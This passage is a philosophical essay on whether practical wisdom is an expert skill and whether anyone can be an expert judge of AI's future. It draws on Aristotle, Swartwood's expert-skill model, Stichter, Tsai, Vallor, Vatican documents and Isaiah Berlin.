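# Practical wisdom as expertise in judging whether AI will go well

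## What is being asked when we ask who can judge AI's future

Practical wisdom, or wisdom for short, is the ability to make reliably good decisions about how to act, all things considered. The Greek word for it is *phronesis*, and philosophers have compared it with skills such as shipbuilding and medicine since Plato and Aristotle. A few contemporary philosophers have revived the comparison, arguing that wisdom is a skill much like the one experienced firefighters use to decide what to do next in a burning building. Psychologists have tried to measure how wise people are.

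People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will turn out well for humanity, and those who cannot settle the question themselves would like to know whose judgment to trust. If practical wisdom is a skill, some people may be skilled at judging AI's future, and the rest of us could consult them much as we consult doctors. But there may be no such skill.

### Three questions in one

"Will AI go well?" combines three questions: what will probably happen, which outcomes would be good, and what people should do now. Answering the first means estimating probabilities, such as how likely it is that AI systems will do most office work by a certain date. Answering the second means ranking outcomes, for instance by deciding whether a rich world in which few people work is better than a poorer one in which most do. Answering the third means choosing among options that somebody actually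 has, such as passing a law or turning down a job.

Suppose a legislator must vote on a two-year ban on using AI systems to diagnose patients without a doctor present. A machine-learning researcher can tell her how often such systems err. A health economist can estimate how many people now go without any diagnosis. A forecaster can put a probability on a serious failure within the two years, and a moral philosopher can explain what patients lose when nobody can give them the reasons for a diagnosis. Even if all four are right, she still does not know how to vote. None of them has told her how heavily deaths from machine error should count against deaths from missed diagnoses, or whether anyone would use the two years to make the systems safer. She needs an all-things-considered judgment, one that weighs every relevant fact and value and not only those of one field or one given goal.

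Decision theory offers a way to combine the reports. For each option, she would multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its value and add up the results, then pick the option with the highest total. This method is useful, but someone must first decide which options and outcomes to include and then value every outcome on a common scale. Most of the hard judgment goes into those two steps, and no specialist in the example has done either.

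More facts would not remove the difficulty, because no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely descriptive premises. The philosophers Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, take this argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. For example, "you ought not to drive while intoxicated" does not follow from "driving while intoxicated puts people at increased risk of injury or death" alone. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, since the premise leaves open whether such risks matter. To make the inference valid, we have to add that you ought not to put people at increased risk of injury or death, which is itself a claim about what one ought to do.

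This argument proves only a modest point of logic. Almost everybody accepts the missing premise in the case of drunk driving, so in practice the accident statistics settle the matter. Someone who thinks field experts are the best judges of AI can reply that the same is true of AI, because everyone agrees that mass death is bad and cures for disease are good, and all the real disagreement is about the facts. That reply is somewhat persuasive for the most extreme outcomes, but much less so for the legislator's bill, where people who agree on every number could still vote differently because they weigh the two kinds of death differently.

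The answers also depend on one another. How AI turns out depends partly on what governments and companies decide, so a forecaster has to predict human decisions as well as technical progress. A minister who treats the forecast as fixed is mistaken, because her own choice could change it.

### Aristotle on wisdom, theory and craft

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, gives the best-known account of what separates the decision from the knowledge that informs it. Aristotle lists several ways the mind reaches truth, including practical wisdom and two others that people easily mistake for it, theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) and craft knowledge (*techne*).

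Craft knowledge is a reasoned ability to make something. An architect has it, and so does a doctor, whose product is health. The goal of a craft is the product rather than the activity of making it, and the craftsman takes that goal for granted. Practical wisdom is not limited in this way. Aristotle's wise person deliberates well about what contributes to a good life in general, not just about a particular good such as health or strength. A surgeon may know exactly how to operate on a frail old man, but judging whether the man should spend his last months recovering from an operation takes more than surgical skill.

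Aristotle adds that we think better of a craftsman's skill if he makes a mistake on purpose than if he blunders, whereas, where wisdom is concerned, a person who knowingly acts badly is worse than one who does so in error. Partly for this reason, he concludes that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a craft. Anyone who models wisdom on skill has to explain this difference away or show that it does not matter.

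Theoretical wisdom is a grasp of the highest and most general truths, the ones that could not be otherwise. Aristotle's examples of people who had it are the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras. He thought they knew remarkable and difficult things that were useless, because they were not looking for human goods. He says they lacked practical wisdom because they did not know what was to their own advantage. The English phrases "theoretical wisdom" and "practical wisdom" suggest two forms of one thing, but the Greek words share no root, and a native speaker would not have heard them that way, according to *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI*, a set of notes on the text.

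Swartwood and Tiberius define the two kinds of wisdom in more modern terms. Theoretical wisdom is understanding how the world is, and practical wisdom is understanding how we ought to conduct ourselves. They imagine a polymath scientist who knows how the universe began, what laws govern it, and even how people tend to behave, but who could still be foolish or vicious, with little sense of what matters in a human life. So theoretical wisdom is not enough for practical wisdom. We also don't need all of it, since most people can live well without knowing the chemistry of plastics or the social structure of ancient Mesopotamia.

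Wise people still need facts. Swartwood and Tiberius say that acting well takes a good grasp of some facts, and Aristotle gives an example. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. Similarly, a person with excellent values who has no idea what current AI systems can do is in a poor position to say what anyone should do about them.

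Aristotle thinks practical wisdom applies to public affairs as well as to running one's own life, so it can bear on the course of a technology. His model of a wise man is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, and he holds that political wisdom and practical wisdom are the same state of mind, though not the same in essence. He also says that nobody deliberates about what he cannot affect. The question of what to do about AI is therefore always a question for someone in particular. A head of state, an engineer at an AI company and an ordinary voter have different options, and a good judge might well give each of them different advice.

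Aristotle also observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians, but that we do not find young people with practical wisdom, because it deals with particular cases, which become familiar only with time. This is a difficulty for judging AI's future, since nobody has lived through the technology's later stages.

### What it takes to be an expert

Calling someone an expert judge of AI's future implies more than that she is thoughtful or well informed. Psychologists who study expertise usually tie the word to performance. *Cultivating Practical Wisdom* (Swartwood 2013), a dissertation that draws heavily on their research, describes expert skill as skill that lets a person perform reliably well and reliably better than non-experts. Similarly, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, reserves the term "expert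 performance" for consistently superior results on tasks that represent the domain. For example, chess masters almost always beat recreational players in tournaments, and medical specialists are far more likely than advanced students to diagnose a disease correctly.

In *Expertise*, the psychologists Bourne, Kole and Healy (2014) define expertise more strictly, as elite or peak performance that very few people ever reach. On that definition, there might be only a handful of experts on AI's future, or none, even if many people judge it rather well. Swartwood's definition is more useful here, since someone looking for advice does not need the best judge in the world.

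An expert must be both reliably good at a task and reliably better at it than others. A gambler who loses less than everybody else at the track is reliably better than the others, but he is not reliably good. Likewise, the most sensible person in a debate about AI may only be less confused than the rest. Crossing a quiet street is the opposite case, since nearly everyone does it well and so nobody is an expert at it.

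Ericsson reports that people whose peers regard them as experts sometimes do no better than novices at the central tasks of their field, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. In one study he cites, auditors with more experience disagreed with each other more than those with less. There may still be experts on AI, but these findings mean that titles, publications and invitations to testify are weak evidence of good judgment. They also raise the recognition problem, which is that people who lack an expertise may be unable to tell who has it.

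To judge expertise, we also have to choose which tasks to look at. We can judge chess players by their games and forecasters by predictions whose dates have passed. It is much less clear which tasks would represent all-things-considered judgment about AI, because the largest decisions are made only once and their effects may take decades to appear.

### Who the judge might be

There are four main answers to the question of who can judge AI's future. The first is people with domain expertise, meaning superior knowledge and problem-solving within one field such as machine learning or economics. The second is skilled forecasters, who have a scored record of giving accurate probabilities for future events, although they currently disagree a good deal about AI. The third is wise people, who may know less than researchers and predict less precisely than forecasters but reliably make better decisions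 when all the considerations are taken into account. The fourth is nobody, because the future of AI may be too new and too uncertain for anyone to judge it both well and better than other people.

These answers can be compatible. One could trust a forecaster about what will probably happen and still ask someone else what to do. They conflict when we ask who should make the final judgment, the one the legislator had to make alone.

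Who counts as wise depends on what wisdom is, and philosophers have offered several theories. Some start from Socrates. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that no one is wiser than Socrates, who is puzzled because he does not think he has any wisdom. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen. The craftsmen know their crafts, but they also claim to know a great deal outside them. Socrates concludes that he is better off in one respect, because he does not claim to know what he does not know. On a humility theory, a person is wise to the extent that she believes she is not wise, or does not believe that she knows the answers to the deepest questions.

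This view is partly right, since a researcher who moves too quickly from neural networks to the fate of civilization could learn from the craftsmen's mistake. But it fails as a full account of wisdom. *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the main objections. Many people who believe they are not wise are correct. A beginner in philosophy who admits that she has no answers is honest, but that does not make her wise. And if wisdom is supposed to guide us in living well, it must involve more than humility. A person who says only that no one can know how AI will go may be right, but that does not help a legislator decide how to vote.

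Other theories identify wisdom with knowledge, justified belief or understanding. Sharon Ryan and Dennis Whitcomb think that a wise person must do well in both academic subjects and matters of living. Shane Ryan replies that we can conceive of wise people in the distant past who knew little science. Stephen Grimm requires three kinds of knowledge: what is good or important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it. His conditions concern a person's own life and call for an assessment of the present rather than a prediction, but they are close to the questions people have to answer about AI. Aristotle held that nobody can be wise without being good, while Whitcomb thinks that a deeply evil person could be wise. If Whitcomb is right, we would also need to know whether a wise adviser on AI is a good person.

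The theory that matters most here is the expert skill model of wisdom, the view that wisdom is the same type of achievement as expert decision-making in areas such as firefighting. Swartwood argues for it on the ground that both come down to understanding how to conduct oneself. The model has two advantages for anyone who wonders whom to trust about AI. First, it concerns decision-making, which is what the legislator has to do, and a person can know a great deal and still decide badly. Second, it ties wisdom to a kind of ability that psychologists have studied in real people at work, so we can ask of a supposedly wise judge, as we would of a fire commander, how she acquired the skill and whether her decisions are better than other people's. The model also has a difficulty, which Matt Stichter, who himself defends a skills-based approach, has discussed. People need feedback on whether their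 past decisions were good in order to develop a skill, and in moral matters such feedback is hard to come by.

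## The view that wisdom is an expert skill

In *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013), Jason Swartwood argues for the model in two stages. He first asks what wisdom is for, and concludes that it is a particular kind of understanding. He then uses psychological research on firefighters, chess players and other experts to argue that they have the same kind of understanding within their own fields. He thinks the first stage has to be philosophical because wisdom is an ideal, and such research alone cannot show how people ought to decide.

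The model describes a fairly modest ideal that he calls real-world wisdom, the approximation to perfect wisdom that at least some people could hope to reach. A perfectly wise person would always conduct herself as excellently as possible, which we should not expect of anyone.

### What wisdom has to do

Decisions about how to live are complex because many considerations bear on them and affect one another, and the person deciding has limited time and attention. Swartwood expects defenders of every major ethical theory to agree, since even utilitarians and Kantians accept that people need experience and judgment to apply moral principles. The decisions are also hard to carry out. A woman may know she should tell a friend that his business plan will fail, and still praise it. To act well, she has to bring her behavior, feelings and motives into line with that judgment, which takes practice.

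For decisions like these, people need an understanding of how to conduct themselves, which Swartwood defines as an ability. Someone has this understanding in a given domain if, across a wide range of situations, she can identify the reasons for action that matter to success, accurately and not by luck. Some of these reasons concern what will achieve the domain's goals. An expert dog trainer notices that a dog avoids looking at people and sees that she should reward it with treats when it does look. Other reasons concern the expert herself. The trainer may see that she is tired and afraid of a difficult dog, and that she must deal with this if the training is to work. Chess players seldom have that problem, because a good move is easy to make once they have found it.

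One reason to think that wisdom is an understanding of this sort is that caring about the right things, such as honesty and other people's welfare, doesn't settle what to do in a particular case. Several of these commitments may be at stake, and a person could act on each of them in many ways. In Swartwood's example, Tamika's friend lies to her. Tamika recognizes that what matters here is honest communication, and that she should confront her friend gently but plainly. If she gets such cases right reliably, and because of her ability, she has what we hope to get from wisdom.

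The ability to manage oneself is a less obvious part of wisdom. The philosopher John McDowell holds that a fully virtuous person is not even tempted to act wrongly. Someone who has to stop himself from telling a racist joke at a party has a worse character than someone to whom the joke never appealed. If McDowell is right, a perfectly wise person would have no temptations to overcome. Real people have them, so Swartwood counts managing oneself as part of real-world wisdom.

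### How a firefighter decides

The evidence about experts comes mainly from the recognition-primed decision model, an account of how experienced people make decisions under real working conditions. Gary Klein and other psychologists developed it by studying firefighters. The model holds that experts recognize a situation as a familiar type, that a workable response comes to mind as they do, and that they seldom list the options and compare them to pick the best.

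A fire commander arrives at a two-story house with smoke pouring from an upstairs window. She has fought many bedroom fires and sees this as another, so she knows which signs to watch, what to expect in the next few minutes, what she can reasonably aim at and what crews usually do. She sends a crew up the stairs with a hose without considering any alternative. If she has a few seconds, she imagines the crew carrying out the plan and looks for anything that could go wrong, such as a staircase that might not hold. If the smoke gets thicker when the crew pours on water, she begins to suspect that she has misread the fire and that it started somewhere else, because she expected the smoke to thin. If the building were instead a warehouse full of chemicals she had never dealt with, she would recognize no pattern and would have to work out a plan from what she knows about fires in general.

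Psychologists have since found support for the model in chess, military tactics, physics problem-solving and grain inspection. Experts do not always find the best option, but they routinely do better than non-experts. The model also makes intuition less mysterious, since a commander who "just knows" what to do is drawing on patterns in her memory. But people develop reliable intuition only where practice gives them clear and accurate feedback, and the philosopher Daniel Jacobson objects that nobody gets such feedback on how to live.

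Swartwood finds three abilities in this description. The commander has an intuitive ability to see what to do quickly and without conscious thought, and a deliberative ability to find or check a decision by slow, conscious reasoning. She also has a meta-cognitive ability to tell when to trust her first impression and when to stop and think.

Swartwood adds two more abilities from the wider research on expertise. Self-regulative ability is the ability to see how to manage one's surroundings, feelings and motives so that one does what one has decided to do. Expert volleyball players, for instance, are good at setting goals for practice, judging their own strategies and adjusting their mental and physical performance. Self-cultivation ability is the ability to plan one's practice, experience and reflection over the long run so that the other abilities improve. The evidence for self-regulation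 is thinner than the evidence for intuition. Swartwood concedes that this research is young, and he generalizes from studies of music, writing and sports to every domain where decisions are hard to carry out.

### The core argument

The argument has three premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. In domains that require complex choices that are hard to carry out, understanding how to conduct oneself will very probably take the form, in real people, of the five abilities.
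2. Wisdom is understanding how to conduct oneself in a domain of that kind.
3. Expert decision-making skill just is the set of five abilities.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that wisdom in real people will very probably consist of the five abilities. Swartwood adds premise 3 and concludes that wisdom is an expert decision-making skill.

He supports premise 1 partly by pointing out that the same abilities turn up across the many domains psychologists have studied. He also explains why they should. People need quick judgments because slow reasoning cannot keep up with so many interacting factors. Quick judgments are often wrong, so people also need slow reasoning to correct them, and some way of deciding which to use. This explanation supports the premise better than the list of domains does, because the limits of human attention affect every decision. Firefighters and chess players work in fields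 much narrower than life as a whole, and they can often tell whether they have succeeded, so what is true of them might not be true of life in general.

Premise 2 is the result of the philosophical stage. Premise 3 is like the claim that being able to ride a bicycle consists of being able to pedal, balance and keep going, so anyone who can do all three can ride.

The conclusion that wisdom is an expert skill is stronger than the premises, since it is unqualified and Premise 1 is only about what is very probable in real people. More importantly, the argument establishes only what wisdom would be like if somebody had it. Swartwood defines the five abilities by their success, as abilities to identify what one *ought* to do, so a person with quick intuitions and careful habits of thought who kept arriving at the wrong answer would not have them. Some people have these abilities for fires, but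 studies of firefighters cannot establish whether anyone has them for life as a whole.

The conclusion is that wisdom is the same type of achievement as fire commanders' expertise, not that fire commanders are wise. Swartwood's later paper, *Practice for Wisdom*, separates two claims that defenders of skill models make. The stronger claim is that wisdom is an instance of some type of expert skill. The weaker claim is only that wisdom shares a particular feature with skills of that type. Good college teaching shares important features with good parenting, although teaching is not a kind of parenting. In the same way, wisdom might include the five abilities and improve with practice even if it were not strictly a skill. Someone who mainly wants to know how people become wise could get much of what she needs from the weaker claim.

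### Whether wise people can explain themselves

Julia Annas and Matt Stichter both compare virtue to practical skills but draw opposite lessons. In Annas's view, a skilled person understands what she is doing. Someone who learns the piano by copying her teacher has not mastered it until she grasps the point of what she copied and can direct her own playing. Similarly, a virtuous person has a unified grasp of the general principles behind her decisions. Stichter objected in 2007 that experts often rely mostly on intuition and cannot put their reasons into words. If virtue is like a skill, he thought, we should not expect virtuous people to be good at explaining themselves.

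The disagreement matters to anyone who wants advice, because an adviser who cannot explain her verdicts leaves us with little besides her record.

Swartwood thinks that each of them is right about part of expertise. Stichter relied on a model of skill that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus developed largely by reflecting on what it is like to exercise skills such as driving. Studies of people who make complex decisions at work show that they think more than that model suggests. Firefighters and chess players rely heavily on intuition, as Stichter said, but they also test their first ideas and reason about unfamiliar cases. Since wisdom includes both kinds of ability, we do not have to choose between an intuitive picture of the wise person and a reflective one.

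This is convincing about what experts can do, but less convincing about whether they can explain it. A commander who stops to test her plan is deliberating, but she may be unable to say which feature of the smoke worried her. Swartwood notes that experts have more abstract and more accurate knowledge of their fields than other people, and takes this to suggest that they can state their reasons to some extent, which is a weaker claim than Annas makes.

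His better argument is specific to wisdom. Chess players learn which moves are good partly by winning and losing, but a person who wonders whether her decisions add up to a good life has to compare them with one another and with her other beliefs. This will lead her to rough principles about what is kind or just. She cannot simply deduce decisions from these principles, but she can use them when her intuition doesn't give her an answer. So a wise person could probably give reasons for much of what she does, even if many fire commanders cannot.

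### Tsai's skill of living well

Cheng-hung Tsai's *Wisdom* (2023) defends a similar view with a shorter argument. A person is wise if and only if she knows how to live well, and she knows how to live well if and only if she has skill or expertise in living well. Therefore she is wise if and only if she has that skill or expertise. The argument is valid, and Tsai treats the first premise as a stipulation about what "wisdom" means, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second premise, that knowing how to live well is a skill.

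That claim is controversial because philosophers disagree about what knowing how to do something is. Intellectualists such as Jason Stanley say that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that such and such is a way to swim. Their opponents, who follow Gilbert Ryle, say that it is having an ability. In *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, Tsai (2023) works out what each side would say about wisdom. He sides with Ryle, but adds that knowing how to live well combines a practical skill in living with a second, articulate skill, which a person uses to explain the first. A wise person therefore lives well and knows why she succeeds. This puts Tsai much closer to Annas than to Stichter on whether wise people can give reasons.

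Tsai claims that wisdom is one kind of skill. If wisdom were identical to skill, every skilled juggler would be wise. If it were only analogous to skill, he thinks, we would still not know what sort of thing it is. Swartwood replies that Tsai may be underrating analogies, since a good one could still teach us important things about wisdom.

Tsai and Swartwood also give the skill different aims. Tsai's wise person is skilled at achieving well-being, which he understands in terms of the overall success of a person's attitudes, such as her desires and aims. Some evil achievements may be good for the people who achieve them, so Tsai has to explain why a successful villain is not wise. Swartwood's wise person is skilled at deciding how to act, all things considered, including the good of other people. This skill is more relevant to somebody voting on a law.

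### Lack of motivation and misuse

According to Swartwood, an objection to his model must identify a real difference between wisdom and skill, and that difference must show either that wisdom is another type of achievement or that it does not consist of the five abilities. Aristotle's remark that craft is about making things, whereas wisdom is about action, does not meet this standard, since firefighters are skilled but do not make anything.

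The objection from motivation is more serious. Linda Zagzebski argues that a person can have a skill and fail to use it, but nobody can have a virtue such as wisdom and fail to act on it. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, collects cases that seem to support her. A tennis expert who plays half-heartedly one afternoon is still an expert, but someone who tries only half-heartedly to save a life shows a flaw in his character. A surgeon who operates only for the money may still be excellent, but a person who helps others only for selfish reasons is not kind. The last case is the deliberate mistake, which Aristotle discussed. A chess master who loses on purpose is as good at chess as ever, but someone who is cruel on purpose is not kind.

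Stichter's reply starts with how people become experts. Common estimates are that this takes ten years or 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, in which learners work on specific things they cannot yet do and look for feedback on their errors. Skills also decline when people stop practicing, so nobody acquires or keeps expertise without caring a great deal about performing well.

He then borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's point that we judge performers as well as performances. A half-hearted expert is good at tennis, but we might deny that she is a good tennis player because she lacks commitment. A surgeon who recommends needless operations because they pay well is a bad doctor, even if she operates well. When we judge people this way, motives matter in skills as they do in virtues.

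This makes wisdom and skill more alike, but a difference remains. The greedy surgeon still has her surgical skill, and we can praise it while deploring her, but it would be odd to say that a man who regularly and knowingly acted badly was still wise.

Swartwood offers three answers. Wisdom might be a decision-making skill plus the motivation to use it. Or the wise person's judgment might be motivating by its nature, unlike the judgments of other experts. He prefers the third answer, that motivation is already part of expert skill, because training shapes a firefighter's fear and concern until they help her decide well. This fits how firefighters learn, but a commander who had stopped caring could presumably still see what to do next.

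The simplest answer, that wisdom is skill plus motivation, seems the safest. It changes the expert-skill model little, since judging well would still be a skill. It also allows for people who judge well but do not live up to their judgment. Robert Nozick, whom Tsai discusses, denied that someone who gave others good advice but lived foolishly would be wise, though that might not matter much to the people who took the advice.

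Another objection is that people can put skills to bad use. An expert firefighter knows better than most of us how to burn down a building, and she would be no less of an expert if she did it. But we would not call someone wise if she used her understanding for evil. Swartwood accepts this difference and explains it by the range of goals involved. Firefighting serves a limited set of goals, so a person can use what she has learned to pursue others. Wisdom concerns what to do in view of everything that matters, so there are no other goals to use it for.

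That is a good answer, but it makes wisdom depend heavily on having the right goals. Like Aristotle, Swartwood distinguishes wisdom from cleverness. A woman who cares only about promoting herself may, after years of practice, develop intuition, deliberation and all the other abilities. She is clever but not wise, because her goals are wrong. On his account, a wise person gets the right general commitments from her upbringing and then develops the abilities that turn them into good decisions. Someone with the right commitments but without those abilities would mean well and decide badly. We can learn a lot about the abilities from research on firefighters, but not which commitments are right or how people with the wrong ones could find out.

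### Whether experts think about their ends

If all experts take their goals for granted, as Aristotle's craftsmen do, then they differ from a wise person, who seems to need to ask which goals are worth pursuing.

Swartwood replies that Aristotle treats the wise person's ultimate end as given too. That end is a flourishing life, and the wise person deliberates about what it amounts to in her circumstances. For example, a woman who discovers that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful may want to be kind to him, but she has to decide whether kindness means sparing him the truth or telling him gently because she suspects he would want to know. Similarly, firefighters want to fight the fire well, which includes protecting the crew, rescuing residents and saving property, and the commander must decide which of these comes first in a particular building.

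Stichter thinks that the firefighter's problem is not the one that calls for wisdom. He holds that virtues such as kindness and honesty are skills that deal with morality, but that virtue, unlike other skills, also needs wisdom about how our activities fit into a good life. Suppose that a tennis player on her way to a match stops to help at a car accident, knowing that she will miss the match. Her judgment that saving lives matters more than playing tennis draws on wisdom, but it does not make her a better tennis player. Similarly, a torturer could be an expert who is thoroughly committed to his work, but if he became wise, he would see that he ought to stop.

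In the conference paper *Critical Reflection on a Flourishing Life*, Stichter (2020) responds to the firefighter example with a distinction from psychology between goal setting, which is deciding what to aim at, and goal striving, which is planning and acting to achieve a goal already adopted. A person returns to goal setting if she looks at the result of her action and reconsiders the goal. The commander who chooses between rescuing a resident and containing the fire is striving, because she is already committed to fighting fires well and is working out how to do so in this case. She would be setting goals if she asked whether firefighters really need to save lives, or whether she wants to be one, as she might after a difficult day. In Stichter's usage, wisdom belongs to goal setting.

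Stichter therefore assigns to ordinary skill much of what other philosophers call wisdom. Rosalind Hursthouse describes an attempt to rescue a child from a fast river. A merely well-meaning person jumps in at once and cannot catch up, while a wise person runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child and then jumps in. Stichter regards the runner's advantage as the kind of know-how that any skilled person has. He reserves wisdom for critical reflection on our ideas about how to live. We need this reflection because we inherit these ideas from our parents, religion and culture, and a person could live up perfectly to a corrupt ideal.

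He leaves open whether wisdom in this sense is a single skill, and suggests that it may draw on several interrelated ones. Checking whether your projects are consistent with your idea of a good life takes that idea for granted, so you may be good at this without being good at questioning the idea. Imagining life from another person's point of view may be a separate skill again. Swartwood counts Stichter, John Hacker-Wright and Kristján Kristjánsson among the critics of skill models of wisdom. All three hold that wisdom differs from ordinary expertise in ways that make expertise a poor model for it.

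Tsai answers the objection directly, arguing that an expert in a field can and should deliberate about the end she is pursuing. This is plausible for some professions. A doctor with a dying patient may have to ask whether the purpose of medicine is to prolong life or to relieve suffering, and she would be a worse doctor if she never asked. Tsai's claim is much less plausible for chess. The torturer is also a hard case, since he could refuse to ask whether torture is worth doing and be no less skilled at it.

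In *Practice for Wisdom*, Swartwood describes a way of reasoning about values that people could practice. He calls it Critical Reflection and illustrates it with an example from Mohandas Gandhi's life, without assuming that Gandhi was wise. A calf at Gandhi's ashram was maimed and in agony, the surgeon had given up hope, and Gandhi had the animal killed painlessly. A neighbor protested that nobody has the right to take life. Gandhi replied that we kill germs with disinfectant, and that people would be grateful to anyone who killed a man running through the streets with a sword, cutting down everyone he met. If those killings are permissible, the neighbor's principle is false. Gandhi then looked for a principle that fit the cases he was sure of. He concluded, roughly, that killing may be right when a person does it selflessly and cannot otherwise sustain her own body or protect those in her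 care, and that killing for the sake of the sufferer is not violence.

People can use this method to work out what a value such as nonviolence requires in a particular case, how to combine it with their other values, and whether to give it up. Swartwood reads Stichter as counting only the last of these as wisdom, but thinks that all three belong to it.

If people can get better at Critical Reflection, they can get better at thinking about ends, which greatly weakens one reason for denying that wisdom is a skill. But the recognition-primed decision model is about people who already know, in general terms, what they are trying to do, so it is not evidence that anyone becomes an expert at questioning goals. The case for the expert skill model is therefore strongest for the part of wisdom that involves applying our values to difficult situations. For the part that involves examining those values,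 the case relies mainly on philosophical argument.

Critical Reflection also has to start from judgments a person already feels sure of. Gandhi could count on his critics to agree about the man with the sword. Someone whose upbringing had made him sure of the wrong things could reflect for years and end up with a consistent set of bad principles. Swartwood makes dialogue with people who disagree part of the process, so the result depends a good deal on whether the person reflecting takes them seriously.

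## The case for treating judgment about AI as wisdom

Swartwood compares wise people with firefighters because both make complex decisions that are hard to carry out. Anyone extending his model to AI has to show that decisions about AI are like that too, and his 2013 paper never mentions AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people need practical wisdom to live well with new technologies, and Vatican officials have written that humanity needs wisdom most of all to face the questions AI raises. Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that successful statesmen rely on a kind of practical wisdom that no science can replace. But none of these writers claims that some people are experts at judging AI's future as others are at fighting fires. That claim is a reconstruction that combines their arguments with Swartwood's.

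### Vallor and the Vatican

In *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor (2016) draws on Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha because she thinks each found a way to form people who could flourish in unpredictable conditions. She concludes that we need better humans as well as better technologies, and she names twelve "technomoral" virtues that such humans would have, including honesty, humility, courage, flexibility and technomoral wisdom. According to Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, people with these virtues could foresee some challenges and respond well to the rest. Vallor describes the virtues as skills and strengths of character that people can deliberately cultivate, so she already accepts something close to a skill model.

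Vallor turns to virtues mainly because of what she calls "acute technosocial opacity". *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018), a review of her book, describes this as a state in which technology, society and politics change so quickly that people cannot form a clear idea of what is happening. If we cannot foresee what a technology will do, we cannot simply choose the policy with the best consequences. Fixed moral rules do not help much either, since people devised them for other circumstances. According to a review of *Technology and the Virtues* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Vallor thinks nothing can replace a flexible and sensitive practical wisdom, which as many people as possible should develop. She therefore hopes for many wise people, although someone looking for an adviser needs only one.

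The same reviewer thinks Vallor sometimes exaggerates how new our situation is. Technology has always shaped people's work, relationships and character. A subsistence farmer, for example, needed a very different sort of industriousness from someone who works in mechanized agriculture.

This criticism helps the case for wisdom. People become wise through experience, so if AI were unlike anything before it, their experience would be of little use, and the rapid change that makes rules and forecasts unreliable would make their judgment unreliable too. The case is strongest if AI is new enough that no set of rules fits it but familiar enough that people can learn something about it from watching governments handle other dangerous technologies.

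In her later work, Vallor asks whether AI could strengthen human wisdom and care instead of devaluing and replacing them. That question is about AI's effect on people's judgment, so it has little bearing on whether wise people can judge AI.

Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education. The note ends with a call for "wisdom of the heart", the virtue that lets us integrate "the whole and its parts, our decisions and their consequences". This virtue is close to all-things-considered judgment. *Antiqua et Nova* also says that the effects of a particular use of AI may be unpredictable at the start, and that families, companies and governments should respond as the effects become clearer.

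They are less helpful on whether this wisdom is a skill. Their examples of human intelligence include a craftsman who can see a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say, and both could have learned this by practice. But they also describe wisdom as a gift for which we need the Holy Spirit's help, and they measure a person's perfection by charity rather than knowledge. A reader who shares their faith might look for a wise judge of AI among humble and kind people, without asking how many hours they had practiced.

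Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). When he presented it, he said that the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace experts, but that it brought "a wisdom concerning the human", according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops. But he also holds that we must examine how an AI system is designed and what view of human beings its data and models contain, as well as whether people use it for good or bad purposes (Catholic News Herald, 2026). Very few people could do that without technical help.

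### Isaiah Berlin on political judgment

*On Political Judgment* (1996), by the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin, gives a much fuller description of how such judgment works. The essay is about statesmen and began as a BBC radio talk, *Political Judgement* (1957). Berlin has no connection with the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a program of psychological research named after the city.

Berlin asks what Bismarck knew that Emperor Joseph II of Austria did not. Joseph was probably cleverer and better read, and Berlin considers him a better man than his more successful contemporaries, yet he was politically inept. Berlin thinks Bismarck's advantage was an ability to take in a great mass of overlapping, constantly changing information, see it as a single pattern, and sense what would lead to what. He suggests calling this "practical wisdom" and compares it with the way parents know their children or conductors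 know their orchestras.

Berlin's best illustration is a driver in desperate haste who comes to a rickety bridge and must decide whether it will bear the car's weight. Some knowledge of engineering would be useful, but the driver has no time to survey the bridge, so the knowledge helps only if it has become a half-instinctive skill. A fire commander uses much the same skill when she sees at once what sort of fire she is facing, and Berlin described it decades before Klein studied firefighters.

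Berlin says it would be obscurantism to deny that science has anything to offer politics. But he adds that a scientist who can analyze one social evil and suggest a remedy can do little, as a scientist, to predict how the remedy will affect distant parts of society. Hanley (2004), in *Political Science and Political Understanding*, reads him as offering political judgment as an alternative to the scientific pursuit of political knowledge. Horcher (2026) places him in the Aristotelian tradition of practical philosophy.

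If Berlin is right about politics, he is probably right about AI policy too. An engineer may understand how a limit on computing power would affect AI training without knowing how it would affect an alliance or an election.

But the gift Berlin describes is not quite wisdom, because wicked people can have it. He sees it in Bismarck, whom he calls "far from admirable". In Swartwood's terms, somebody with this gift and bad goals is clever but not wise, so Berlin describes at most the part of wisdom that lets people see how things work and what will succeed.

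Berlin also doubts that anyone can teach the gift. Joseph Carlsmith (2012), in *The Bed, the Map and the Butterfly*, complains that this leaves would-be strategists with nothing to do, since they either have the gift or don't. Carlsmith prefers the view of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought that theory should educate a commander's mind beforehand and not go with him to the battlefield. Carlsmith argues that statesmen have absorbed many theories, which help them pick out what matters in a new situation even if they couldn't say how. On this view, Berlin's gift looks much more like an expert skill that a person can build through study and practice.

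### The argument from structure

Vallor and Berlin mostly argue that other methods fail, either because nobody can predict enough or because no science is general enough. A more direct argument for wisdom starts from the kind of decision AI requires.

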